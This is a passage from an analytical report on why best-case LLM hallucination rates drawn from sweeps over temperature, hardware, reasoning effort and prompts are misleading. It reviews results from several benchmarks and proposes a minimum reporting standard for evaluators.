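| Hallucination rate | GLM-4.7-thinking, temperature 0 | GLM-4.7-thinking, 0.6 | GLM-4.7-thinking, 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, temperature 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
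| Research questions | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medical guidelines | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Coding | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The averages differ by no more than 0.4 points for either model, and Fan and colleagues call the effect negligible. Rates on single subjects vary more, with GLM-4.7's rate on legal cases ranging from 64.6% to 69.4%. That spread could be chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and a model that gets one claim wrong may well get related ones wrong too. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if all the claims were independent. The lowest rate is also at the middle temperature, whereas a steady effect of temperature would put it at the lowest or highest.

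The table also shows how easily a sweep can produce a misleadingly low figure. Choosing GLM-4.7's best temperature separately for each subject would give an average of 75.9%, more than one percentage point below its average at any single temperature. Most of that improvement would probably disappear on new questions.

Fan and colleagues also cite a medical study by Omar and colleagues (2025), which found that setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly reduce hallucinations in models given adversarial prompts about clinical decisions. This doesn't rule out a small effect, but it is further evidence against the common advice that temperature 0 keeps a model factual.

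#### Two tests from 2026

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors by language models. They took 1,000 factual questions that Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly at temperature 0, with an average probability of at least 95% for the tokens of the wrong answer. They then sampled ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Wrong answer persisted (Mistral-7B / Qwen3-8B) | Right answer appeared (Mistral-7B / Qwen3-8B) |
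|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% / 96% | 1% / 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% / 87% | 4% / 3% |
| 0.7 | 68% / 72% | 7% / 6% |
| 1.0 | 44% / 50% | 12% / 11% |

A higher temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, or with incoherent text. The test also favours higher temperatures, because it includes only questions that the model got wrong at temperature 0. It leaves out questions that the model gets right at 0 and wrong at 1.0, so raising the temperature could only improve the score.

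The persistence figures are lower than the models' token probabilities imply. A model that assigns 95% probability to each token of a four-token answer should repeat that answer about 81% of the time at temperature 1.0. Persistence may therefore mean that the wrong answer recurred across several of the ten samples, which is a stricter standard. The questions also have a right answer to recall, so the results show little about whether a model would report that a document lacks the information.

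Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, asked GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements. Software counted the errors the model introduced, such as a technology that did not exist when the applicant held the job, or a cloud service that was not in the original job description. They ran the test without safeguards, and again with a full set that included stricter prompts, automatic checks and a second model as reviewer.

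| Errors per résumé | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| All safeguards | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

As the temperature rose, errors became less common without safeguards and more common with them, but neither trend is secure. In the first row, the standard deviation between résumés is larger than the mean at every temperature, so a few bad résumés could account for the differences. The second row contains only three, four, four and six errors in total. Indukuri and Agrawal are cautious about the first trend. They put more weight on the number of anachronistic technologies in the second row, which rose from one to four, and suggest that models follow instructions less reliably at higher temperatures.

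Temperature probably changes fabrication a little, and the direction varies between models and tasks. A change of two percentage points is minor for a model that fabricates on a quarter of probes. Even half a point would matter for a model like GLM 4.5, whose rate is under 2%, but a sweep with 126 probes is too small to distinguish an effect that small from selection bias.

### Hardware

Roig compared seven models on NVIDIA and AMD servers at temperature 0 and a context length of 32K tokens. Each model's fabrication rate differed between the two platforms by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. He treats these differences as noise because two NVIDIA servers of the same type differed by 2.4 points on one model.

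The AMD rate was lower for six of the seven models and averaged 1.3 points lower across all seven. If each platform were equally likely to come out ahead, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a real difference, particularly since two of the seven are versions of the same model. Even if the difference is real, the chips may not be the cause, because the two groups of servers ran different versions of vLLM, the program that served the models.

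Roig also argues that the platform matters less than the temperature. For six models, overall accuracy varied by 1.3 to 3.6 points across the four temperatures, but by only 0.3 to 0.9 points between the platforms. This comparison exaggerates the effect of temperature, because even if neither choice mattered, the gap between the highest and lowest of four noisy results would be about twice as large, on average, as the gap between two. But the average spread across temperatures is nearly four times the average gap between platforms, so temperature still seems to have the larger effect on accuracy. Roig doesn't give the spreads needed to check whether this is also true of fabrication.

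Results from the Intel servers were similar. At temperature 1.0, the overall accuracy of each of seven models differed by at most 1.5 points between platforms.

#### Why identical settings can give different answers

Rounding differences between machines can change a model's answer even at temperature 0. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests the server processes together). If one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

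*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how results varied across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, with models always choosing the most likely next token. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format that rounds heavily, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds far less, the variation almost disappeared.

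AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently on each machine, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. So for the model with the 9-point standard deviation, running at temperature 0 on different hardware was roughly as random as sampling.

The effect on Roig's fabrication rates is probably much smaller. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers a contest problem, so one changed token is more likely to alter the result than it is with document questions, where many answers are a name, a number or a short refusal. Roig also used more questions. Still, the finding explains how two identical servers can give different answers at temperature 0, and it means that adding a platform to a sweep adds another partly random draw.

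### DeepSeek V3.1: 6.35% or 14.38%?

Roig found one difference between platforms that was far too large to be ordinary noise. At 32K and temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 6.35% of probes on the NVIDIA servers and 14.38% on the AMD servers. It was also two to three points less accurate overall on AMD.

The fabrication rate on AMD hardware was 14.38% at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. If each rate comes from 1,008 answers, that is 145 fabricated answers at each temperature. Random sampling is unlikely to produce the same total three times, so the temperature setting may have had little or no effect on that server. On NVIDIA hardware, the rate rose gradually with temperature.

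Roig suspects the serving software caused the difference. The AMD servers used a custom build of vLLM from October 14, 2025, while the NVIDIA servers used a version downloaded about two months later. He says he and his colleagues had previously seen the opposite pattern, with lower scores for this model on NVIDIA hardware, but it disappeared once they controlled for the vLLM version.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On the AMD servers at 128K, DeepSeek V3.1 had normal-looking rates that varied with temperature, and it reached its best overall accuracy at that length, 90.45%. If the older software caused the problem, either its effect depended on document length or Roig changed something between the tests.

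The choice between the two rates greatly affects DeepSeek V3.1's ranking. It is fourth in the best-case table at 32K with 6.35%. With 14.38% it would be eighth, behind Qwen3 Coder 480B, and six models instead of seven would have rates below 10%. Testing it at four temperatures on the AMD servers alone would probably not have revealed the problem, since three of the four results were identical.

Roig says the NVIDIA results better represent what the model can do. Other tests of the model at 32K are closer to the AMD rate. The model averaged 17.3% over four question sets in Roig's first study, and Lewis's average in June 2026 implies about 14.4%. Those tests used other questions or may have used the same faulty software, so they don't show that 6.35% is wrong. But a best-case table reports the lower of two conflicting results, which is the right choice if a fault raised the higher one but not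 if a fault or a lucky run lowered the other.

### The choice of questions

Writing new questions of the same kind can also change the rate. In his first study, Roig gave ten models four sets of 150 probes about the same documents, all at temperature 0.4. Qwen3 235B's fabrication rates on the four sets were 11.2%, 18.5%, 16.2% and 16.0%, a range of 7.3 points with no change in the settings.

That range is about what chance would produce. If the model always invents an answer to some probes and never to others, a rate of 15.5% on 150 probes has a standard error of 3.0 points. The highest and lowest of four such rates will therefore be about six points apart on average. Most of the other models varied less. The average range across the ten models was 3.5 points, and the range for Granite 4.0 H Small, which fabricated on more than half the probes in every set, was 0.7 points.

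The differences between Roig's two studies are larger.

| Fabrication rate at 32K | First study, about 11 probes | First study, four sets of 150 | March study, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.0% |
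| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.5% |

Roig reasonably attributes Qwen3 Next's 40.9% to the small number of probes. But sample size can't explain why the model's rate was 19.9% on 600 probes and 7.0% in the March study. The difference is more than four standard errors, even if each probe counts as only one observation. Taking the lowest rate in a sweep would lower the March figure somewhat, but by much less than 13 points. The documents, the mix of probe types or the software may have changed between the studies, and the published results don't show which.

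Accuracy can also change when the documents are regenerated. Roig generated four sets of documents at 128K from the same recipe, and overall accuracy varied across them by 1.5 points for the two best models in that test and by 6.1 points for Granite 4.0 H Small.

An easy question set barely biases the choice between temperatures, but it biases comparisons between reports much more. A reader who sees a rate of 7.0% for Qwen3 Next in one table and 19.9% in another might attribute the difference to better settings, when the two tests also used different questions.

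### Reasoning effort and web search

Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models on HalluHard's legal questions.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 17.6 percentage points, many times the effect of temperature in the same benchmark. As reasoning effort increased further, the rate rose at medium effort and fell again at high effort. For Claude Opus 4.5, the level of effort made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which gives them more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high effort.

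GPT-5.2 defaults to medium effort when reasoning is on. A report that gave only the model's lowest rate would show 25.7%, while the default gives 33.5%. Some of that gap may be chance, but a customer who switched to high effort could reasonably hope for a lower rate, at a higher cost per answer.

Reasoning doesn't help every model. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2's average hallucination rate across all four subjects rose from 75.8% to 76.8%, and its rate on coding questions rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. Lewis's results on Roig's benchmark were also mixed. Nemotron 3 Super did much better with reasoning, while Qwen3.6-27B did clearly worse.

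Web search has a large average effect, but it too depends on the subject.

| Hallucination rate, without search → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search reduced Claude's hallucination rate on medical guidelines by 56 points. It slightly raised each model's rate in one subject, legal cases for GPT-5.2 and coding for Claude, but both increases are small enough to be noise.

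On research questions, Fan and colleagues separated reference failures, where the cited source does not exist or the citation details are wrong, from content failures, where the source does not support the claim. With search, GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and its content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Content failures fell proportionally less in both models, partly because the models could not open the PDF files that many papers come in.

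These effects are far too large for selection bias to explain. But a model with web search is arguably a different product from the same model without it, and the lowest rate across both conditions would not apply to a customer whose system has no search.

### The wording of the prompt

Prompts had their largest effect in Indukuri and Agrawal's résumé test. With no safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano introduced 62 errors into the 25 résumés at temperature 0. When they added only instructions not to invent or change details such as employers and qualifications, the count fell to zero. Their other safeguards were unnecessary at this setting, and versions of the system that included them produced two to four errors.

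The true error rate could still be above zero, since the test covered only 25 résumés, and Indukuri and Agrawal did not test the instructions alone at other temperatures or on other models. But the fall from 62 errors to zero is much larger than any change they found by varying the temperature. The unprotected model made at least 43 errors at every temperature they tried.

Even the format around a question can matter. Chat models normally receive each question inside a fixed template that marks who is speaking. Huang and colleagues asked three models 22,267 factual questions, once in the official template with an instruction to reply with only a name, and once as a bare question followed by a space for the answer.

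| Confident errors | Official template | Bare question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 924 | 378 |

These counts include only wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The bare prompt may have made the models less certain without making them more accurate, in which case a user who can't see the probabilities would notice no improvement. The table is therefore better evidence that prompts change a model's confidence than that they change its overall hallucination rate.

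Telling a model to admit ignorance can make it withhold correct answers. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident, and tested it on questions that the models had previously answered confidently and correctly. Qwen3-8B kept 65% of its correct answers and lost 209. A tester searching for the prompt with the lowest hallucination rate could easily pick an instruction like this one, and the rate alone would not show how many correct answers the model had stopped giving.

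## Whether a user can obtain the best-case rate

GLM 4.5's lowest rate of 1.19% can help a customer only if they can run the model as Roig did to get that result. The customer has to know the temperature and serving software he used, have documents of a similar length, and use a service that allows the same settings.

### Finding the setting

The best-case table doesn't list the settings that produced each lowest rate, and a reader can work out only a few of them from Roig's other results. GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.6, for example, reached their lowest rates on the AMD servers at temperature 0. GLM 4.5's lowest rate matches neither of its published rates at that temperature, so a reader can't tell which temperature to use. Temperature 0 is an unreliable guess, since it gave the lowest rate in just under half of Roig's combinations.

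A user who knows the temperature setting may still not get the best-case rate. At temperature 0, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 3.37% of probes on the AMD servers and 5.70% on the NVIDIA servers. If the gap is due to chance, customers on either platform will probably get a rate nearer 4.5%, the average of the two. If the hardware or its software causes the gap, customers on AMD servers can expect about 3.4% and those on NVIDIA servers about 5.7%.

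The software is also hard to match. Roig's NVIDIA servers ran the version of vLLM tagged "latest" in December 2025. Anyone who downloads "latest" today will get a newer version, and DeepSeek V3.1's two very different rates suggest that the version can affect the hallucination rate.

### Services that fix the temperature

All of Roig's models are open-weight, so a company that runs one on its own servers can choose any temperature, but customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often can't.

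In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. Customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so under this rule they cannot set a temperature for these models. They can still set one for GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off, but that could easily raise the hallucination rate by more than the best temperature lowers it. When Fan and colleagues turned reasoning off in GPT-5.2, its hallucination rate on legal questions was far higher than at any reasoning effort they tried.

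Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature and two related settings that restrict the model to the most likely next tokens. The *Claude Fable 5* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists 1.0 as the only temperature a customer may set for that earlier model.

Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any value a customer sends. A customer who asks for temperature 0 gets the default without an error message. A tester who sweeps either model over four temperatures might unknowingly run the same test four times, and any difference between the highest and lowest rates would be due to chance.

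Customers of all three companies can still choose the reasoning effort on many models, so a best-case rate over effort levels is easier to obtain than one over temperatures, as long as the report names the level. Customers also have to set that level themselves, because defaults differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a company that switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying the effort moves up a level.

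A company can also lose the model it tuned. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, lists a similar change for Gemini 4 Argon, whose Gemini API requests will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, 2026. Argon at high effort is tied for the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini API customers will no longer be able to use it. They could get the same rate from Carbon by lowering the effort to medium. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep the same weights and software for as long as it likes.

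### Longer documents

Roig chose the best temperature and platform separately for each document length. A customer who finds the best temperature for 32K documents doesn't know whether it is also the best for 128K, and Roig's published results don't show how well the best setting at one length works at another.

The rates themselves carry over badly.

| Lowest fabrication rate | 32K | 128K | 200K |
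|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next have the same rate with 32K documents, but GLM 4.6 fabricates nearly seven times as often as Qwen3 Next with 200K documents. GLM 4.7 improves between 32K and 128K and then gets much worse, so even the direction of the change is hard to predict. GLM 4.5 Air is second in the best-case table at 32K but seventh at 128K, with a rate of 12.43%.

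A company could write software that picks a temperature based on the number of tokens in each request, but it would first have to run a sweep at every length. This would hardly help with GLM 4.6. At 200K tokens, its hallucination rate is 69.53% at the best setting and 71.62% at the most accurate one, so the company needs a different model or shorter documents.

A rate measured on single questions, as in Roig's study, may also not hold in a long conversation. In HalluHard's three-turn conversations, Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns on the subjects that required citations. Models see their own earlier answers and can repeat the mistakes in them. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. On coding questions, the rate tended to fall, possibly because the follow-up questions were narrower.

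### Scores from different settings

A customer wants a model that finds the facts in the documents and doesn't invent any. Roig calls the first ability grounding and measures it as accuracy on questions that can be answered from a single document. He compares grounding with fabrication for 13 models at 32K, but takes each score from the setting that was best for it, so a single setting may not achieve both.

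| | Best grounding | Lowest fabrication | Grounding at the most accurate setting | Fabrication at the most accurate setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% | 91.07% | 5.75% |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.32% | 6.55% | 96.63% | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.22% | 6.35% | 97.22% | 6.35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.23% | 44.44% | 82.24% | 44.44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% | 89.95% | 53.04% |

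Three of the 13 models, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 4B, each reached both of their best scores at one setting. For the other ten, the most accurate setting missed at least one of the two best scores, usually by less than a point.

Roig wanted to show that grounding and fabrication are separate abilities, and the mixed settings don't undermine that. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B find facts about equally well, yet their lowest fabrication rates differ by 46 points. At their most accurate settings, their fabrication rates differ by 47 points.

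The pairing is more of a problem for someone buying GLM 4.5 Air, who might expect both 91.47% grounding and 3.37% fabrication. The setting with 3.37% fabrication was 1.2 points less accurate overall than the one with 5.75%. Since overall accuracy includes the probes, the more accurate setting must have been noticeably better on the other questions. The better choice for a company depends on how often its users ask about things that aren't in the documents.

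### Loops at temperature 0

A setting with little fabrication may still lose answers at temperature 0, because the model can get stuck in a loop. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes picks a less likely token and escapes the loop. Roig gives this explanation for the pattern in his coherence loss figures.

| Responses lost to looping | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
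| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Roig lists ten models with significant coherence loss. For eight of them, the loss fell with every increase in temperature, a much more consistent pattern than any he found for fabrication. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable response to one question in seven. Even at 0.7, within the range Roig recommends as a compromise, it failed to give a usable response to about one in sixteen.

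Roig emphasises that GLM 4.7's looping rate was 48 times higher at temperature 0 than at 1.0. That ratio is unreliable because the rate at 1.0 was only 0.05%, or one response in 2,000, so a few more loops at that setting could shrink the ratio a great deal. The absolute difference is 2.5 percentage points, a far smaller problem than the model's fabrication rate at that length, which is nearly 47% at best.

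Small rates still add up in a large company. At 128K and temperature 0, GLM 4.7 lost 0.29% of its responses to looping. Roig calculates that a company where 1,000 people each ask ten questions a day would have about 640 failures a month, compared with none at temperature 1.0. Most models hardly loop with 32K documents, so a company with short documents can mostly ignore the problem.

Roig suggests trying a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. That might stop the loops without the loss of accuracy that a higher temperature can cause, but he hasn't tested it.

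### What a company can find out for itself

Supporters of tuning can reply that a company doesn't need Roig's settings because it can run a sweep on its own documents. AI companies expect their customers to do this. Anthropic tells developers who move to Claude Fable 5.2 to compare effort levels again on their own tests, and OpenAI recommends its "xhigh" effort level only where a customer's tests show a clear benefit. A company that follows this advice can also measure fabrication, accuracy and looping together at one setting, which is more useful than a separate best score for each.

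A company needs more probe questions to detect a smaller difference between settings. If the true fabrication rates at two settings are 3.37% and 5.75%, it needs about 1,200 independent questions per setting for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the rates are 1.19% and 1.88%, it needs about 5,000 per setting. Asking the same questions at both settings would reduce these numbers somewhat. A large company could manage either test, especially if it generates the questions by program as Roig did, but a small one probably couldn't manage the second.

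If two settings are too close to tell apart, though, the small company will get only a slightly higher hallucination rate by choosing the wrong one. The gains from tuning the temperature are usually small anyway, both in Roig's study and on HalluHard.

Customers will get roughly the ordinary rate whatever temperature they choose, which is a good reason not to worry about the setting but also weakens the case for printing the lowest rate.

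### Ten thousand questions a month

If people send a document assistant 10,000 questions a month about things its 32K tokens of documents don't contain, GLM 4.5 would invent 119 answers at its lowest rate, 1.19%. At its most accurate setting, where the rate is 1.88%, it would invent 188. GLM 4.5 Air would invent 337 at its lowest rate, 3.37%.

If a manager uses the figure of 119 to decide how many people to hire to check answers, and the company runs GLM 4.5 at its most accurate setting, the checkers will face 69 more invented answers a month than planned. A researcher who only wants to know whether tuning gets rid of fabrication can use the same figure without being misled.

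A manager who expects 188 invented answers a month will be about right with 32K documents but will expect far too few with longer ones. At 128K, GLM 4.5's lowest rate is 3.19%, or 319 a month.

A user who runs GLM 4.5 Air at its most accurate setting would get 575 invented answers a month, not 337. Comparing the two models by their lowest rates also understates the advantage of GLM 4.5. By that comparison it would give 218 fewer invented answers a month, but with both models at their most accurate settings it would give 387 fewer. If GLM 4.5 costs more to run, a buyer who relies on the best-case table could wrongly decide that it isn't worth the money.

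## What a report needs so that rates can be compared

A buyer can compare two models' hallucination rates only if the testers chose settings and measured the rates the same way. Official guidance on testing language models already covers much of what this comparison requires, but it has gaps that matter for best-case rates.

### Existing guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has detailed rules on tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside organisations that test models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is the network's first best-practice guide.

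The International Network says evaluators should adjust prompts or settings on different data from the data behind the final result. It calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in the field. It suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, justify their choice of temperature, name the company or software that served the model, ask each question several times and state the uncertainty.

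Those proportions work poorly for hallucination tests. With 126 probe questions, the number Roig probably used at 32K, only 25 to 38 would be left for the reported result. If a model always invents an answer to 1.5% of possible probes and never to the rest, a reporting set of that size has a 56% to 69% chance of containing none of those probes, so the tester would usually publish a rate of 0%. The network does say that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A tester who can generate questions by program should make the reporting set the larger one.

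The guide doesn't ask evaluators to try the same number of settings on each model, so an evaluator could follow it and still give one model more chances to get a low rate. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to what it can do. Tests that measure a fabrication rate are arguably of this kind. The guide's advice on tuning makes just as much sense for them, but an evaluator could reasonably think the guide doesn't apply.

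The network's guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The network was still citing the draft in July.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of the draft's practices for evaluators, such as documenting their settings, considering whether to publish results for each question as well as totals, and qualifying their claims. It also accepts that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which gives some support to the first view.

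The draft treats the number of runs per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers think several runs should be a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own study of 14 models. Two models with the same accuracy can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. This difference matters for fabrication too. A company can write a special rule for a type of question that always goes wrong, but it needs another safeguard against unpredictable errors, such as asking twice and comparing the answers.

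### Which questions the interval covers

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), deals with uncertainty. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to hallucination rates. A buyer nearly always wants the generalized rate, because users won't ask the benchmark's questions.

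The interval for a hallucination rate is wider when the rate describes a wider population of questions than when it describes only the benchmark, because it also has to allow for chance in which questions the tester wrote. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the population it represents.

To get an interval for the population, a tester should first average the runs of each question. If $q_i$ is the share of runs in which the model fabricates on probe $i$, and $\bar q$ is the average over $N$ probes, the standard error is

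$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-\bar q)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

Treating every run as a separate observation would make the interval too narrow whenever a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The formula fails when there are few fabrications, and with none it gives a standard error of zero. GLM 4.5 had a rate of 0.0% in Roig's first study. The 95% upper limit on its true rate is 3.3% if all 88 answers were independent, but 24% if the model responds to each of the 11 or so probes the same way every time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 different probes and no fabrications.

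AI 800-3 also proposes generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models and got narrower intervals than simpler methods gave, but the method requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which an average score does not. For example, some of the language models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about simple tables and a set about formal logic, but on the table problems they were more consistent within each problem and varied more from one problem to the next.

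Better intervals don't remove selection bias. If a tester calculates an interval around the lowest of twelve rates as though that setting had been the only one, the interval is centred in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN to allow for the selection, and retesting the chosen setting on fresh questions avoids the bias.

### What published results leave out

Few testers publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked what information was reported with them. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic item about how the tester had prompted the model or generated its answers. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers had provided 16.6% of these items and the developers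 none.

98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can rarely check one tester's figure against another's. In 51.9% of cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues set.

Much of their data comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection for test results. It has fields for temperature, the prompt template, reasoning, maximum answer length and top-p (a setting that restricts the model to the most likely tokens). Another field shows whether the tester made the model. A tester could enter a whole sweep as one record per setting. But none of these fields records how many other settings the tester tried, so the best result from a sweep of 50 settings could look the same as the result from the only setting someone ran.

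Reuel and colleagues propose Evaluation Cards, a format that combines such records with information about the benchmark and the model. Because evaluators seldom fill in long new forms, the format includes only items that are likely to appear in published documents. It leaves out commitments made before a test, which Reuel and colleagues leave to preregistration, where researchers publish their plan before collecting data. These choices make the format easier to adopt, but the cards will omit any setting that a tester tried and never mentioned. Reuel and colleagues class STREAM, another proposed standard for reporting evaluations, as a partial framework for written reports that doesn't cover data from individual runs.

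### A minimum report

A report that prints a best-case hallucination rate should contain at least the following.

1. The rate at a setting that the tester fixed before seeing any results, normally the maker's default. Rankings should use this rate, because it has no selection bias and describes what most users get. A dated plan, published before the test, lets readers confirm that the tester didn't choose the setting afterwards.
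2. The rate at every setting in the sweep, including any that failed. A user can then look up the setting closest to their own.
3. The number of settings tried for each model, which should be the same for all of them, since extra tries lower the minimum. If some models allow fewer settings, the tester should compare best cases only over those that all of them share.
4. The best-case rate, labelled as such, with its setting named and its value measured on fresh questions.
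5. The highest rate and the gap between it and the lowest. These show what a user risks by configuring the model badly. Selection biases the highest rate upward, so it also needs fresh questions if anyone is going to rely on it.
6. The number of questions, the number of runs per question and an interval that treats questions as the unit.
7. Accuracy on ordinary questions, refusals and coherence loss, all at the same setting as the fabrication rate beside them. Otherwise a model can look good by declining to answer.
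8. The length of the documents, the full prompt, the reasoning effort, the serving software or service, its version and the dates of the test. DeepSeek V3.1's two very different rates would be a mystery without the software's build dates.
9. The result of every run of every question at every setting. With these, other people can recalculate the intervals or estimate the selection bias for themselves.

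Roig's March study meets several of these requirements. He ran each setting eight times, used the same prompts on every platform, reported results separately by document length, and gave accuracy and fabrication at a single setting in his main results. He also identified the serving software, though not always its exact version. He describes the raw outputs as released in his abstract, but says in his data statement that he will release them in the future. Publishing them would satisfy the last requirement and let readers work out most of the missing items.

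The best-case table omits the winning settings, is based on unequal numbers of tries per model, and includes no test on fresh questions. Roig writes that eight runs make it possible to calculate 95% confidence intervals, but his tables contain none. Intervals based only on the differences between runs would be misleading anyway, especially at temperature 0.

### A specimen report for two models

Alder and Birch are two invented models that answer questions about documents. Each offers four levels of reasoning effort and defaults to medium. The tester runs all four levels on 1,000 probes, then runs the default and the best level on 2,000 new ones, asking each probe once. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

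| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Default rate (medium effort), fresh probes** | **8.8% (7.6–10.1)** | **6.0% (5.0–7.1)** |
| Best-case rate (high effort), fresh probes | 3.6% (2.9–4.5) | 5.2% (4.3–6.3) |
| Sweep: reasoning off | 13.9% | 7.8% |
| Sweep: low effort | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Sweep: medium effort | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Sweep: high effort | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Gap between highest and lowest in sweep | 10.7 points | 3.1 points |
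| Settings tried | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly, medium / high | 94% / 89% | 93% / 93% |
| Ordinary questions wrongly refused, medium / high | 2% / 7% | 3% / 3% |

The notes under such a table would list the document length, prompt, temperature, software version and dates, and link to the result for each question.

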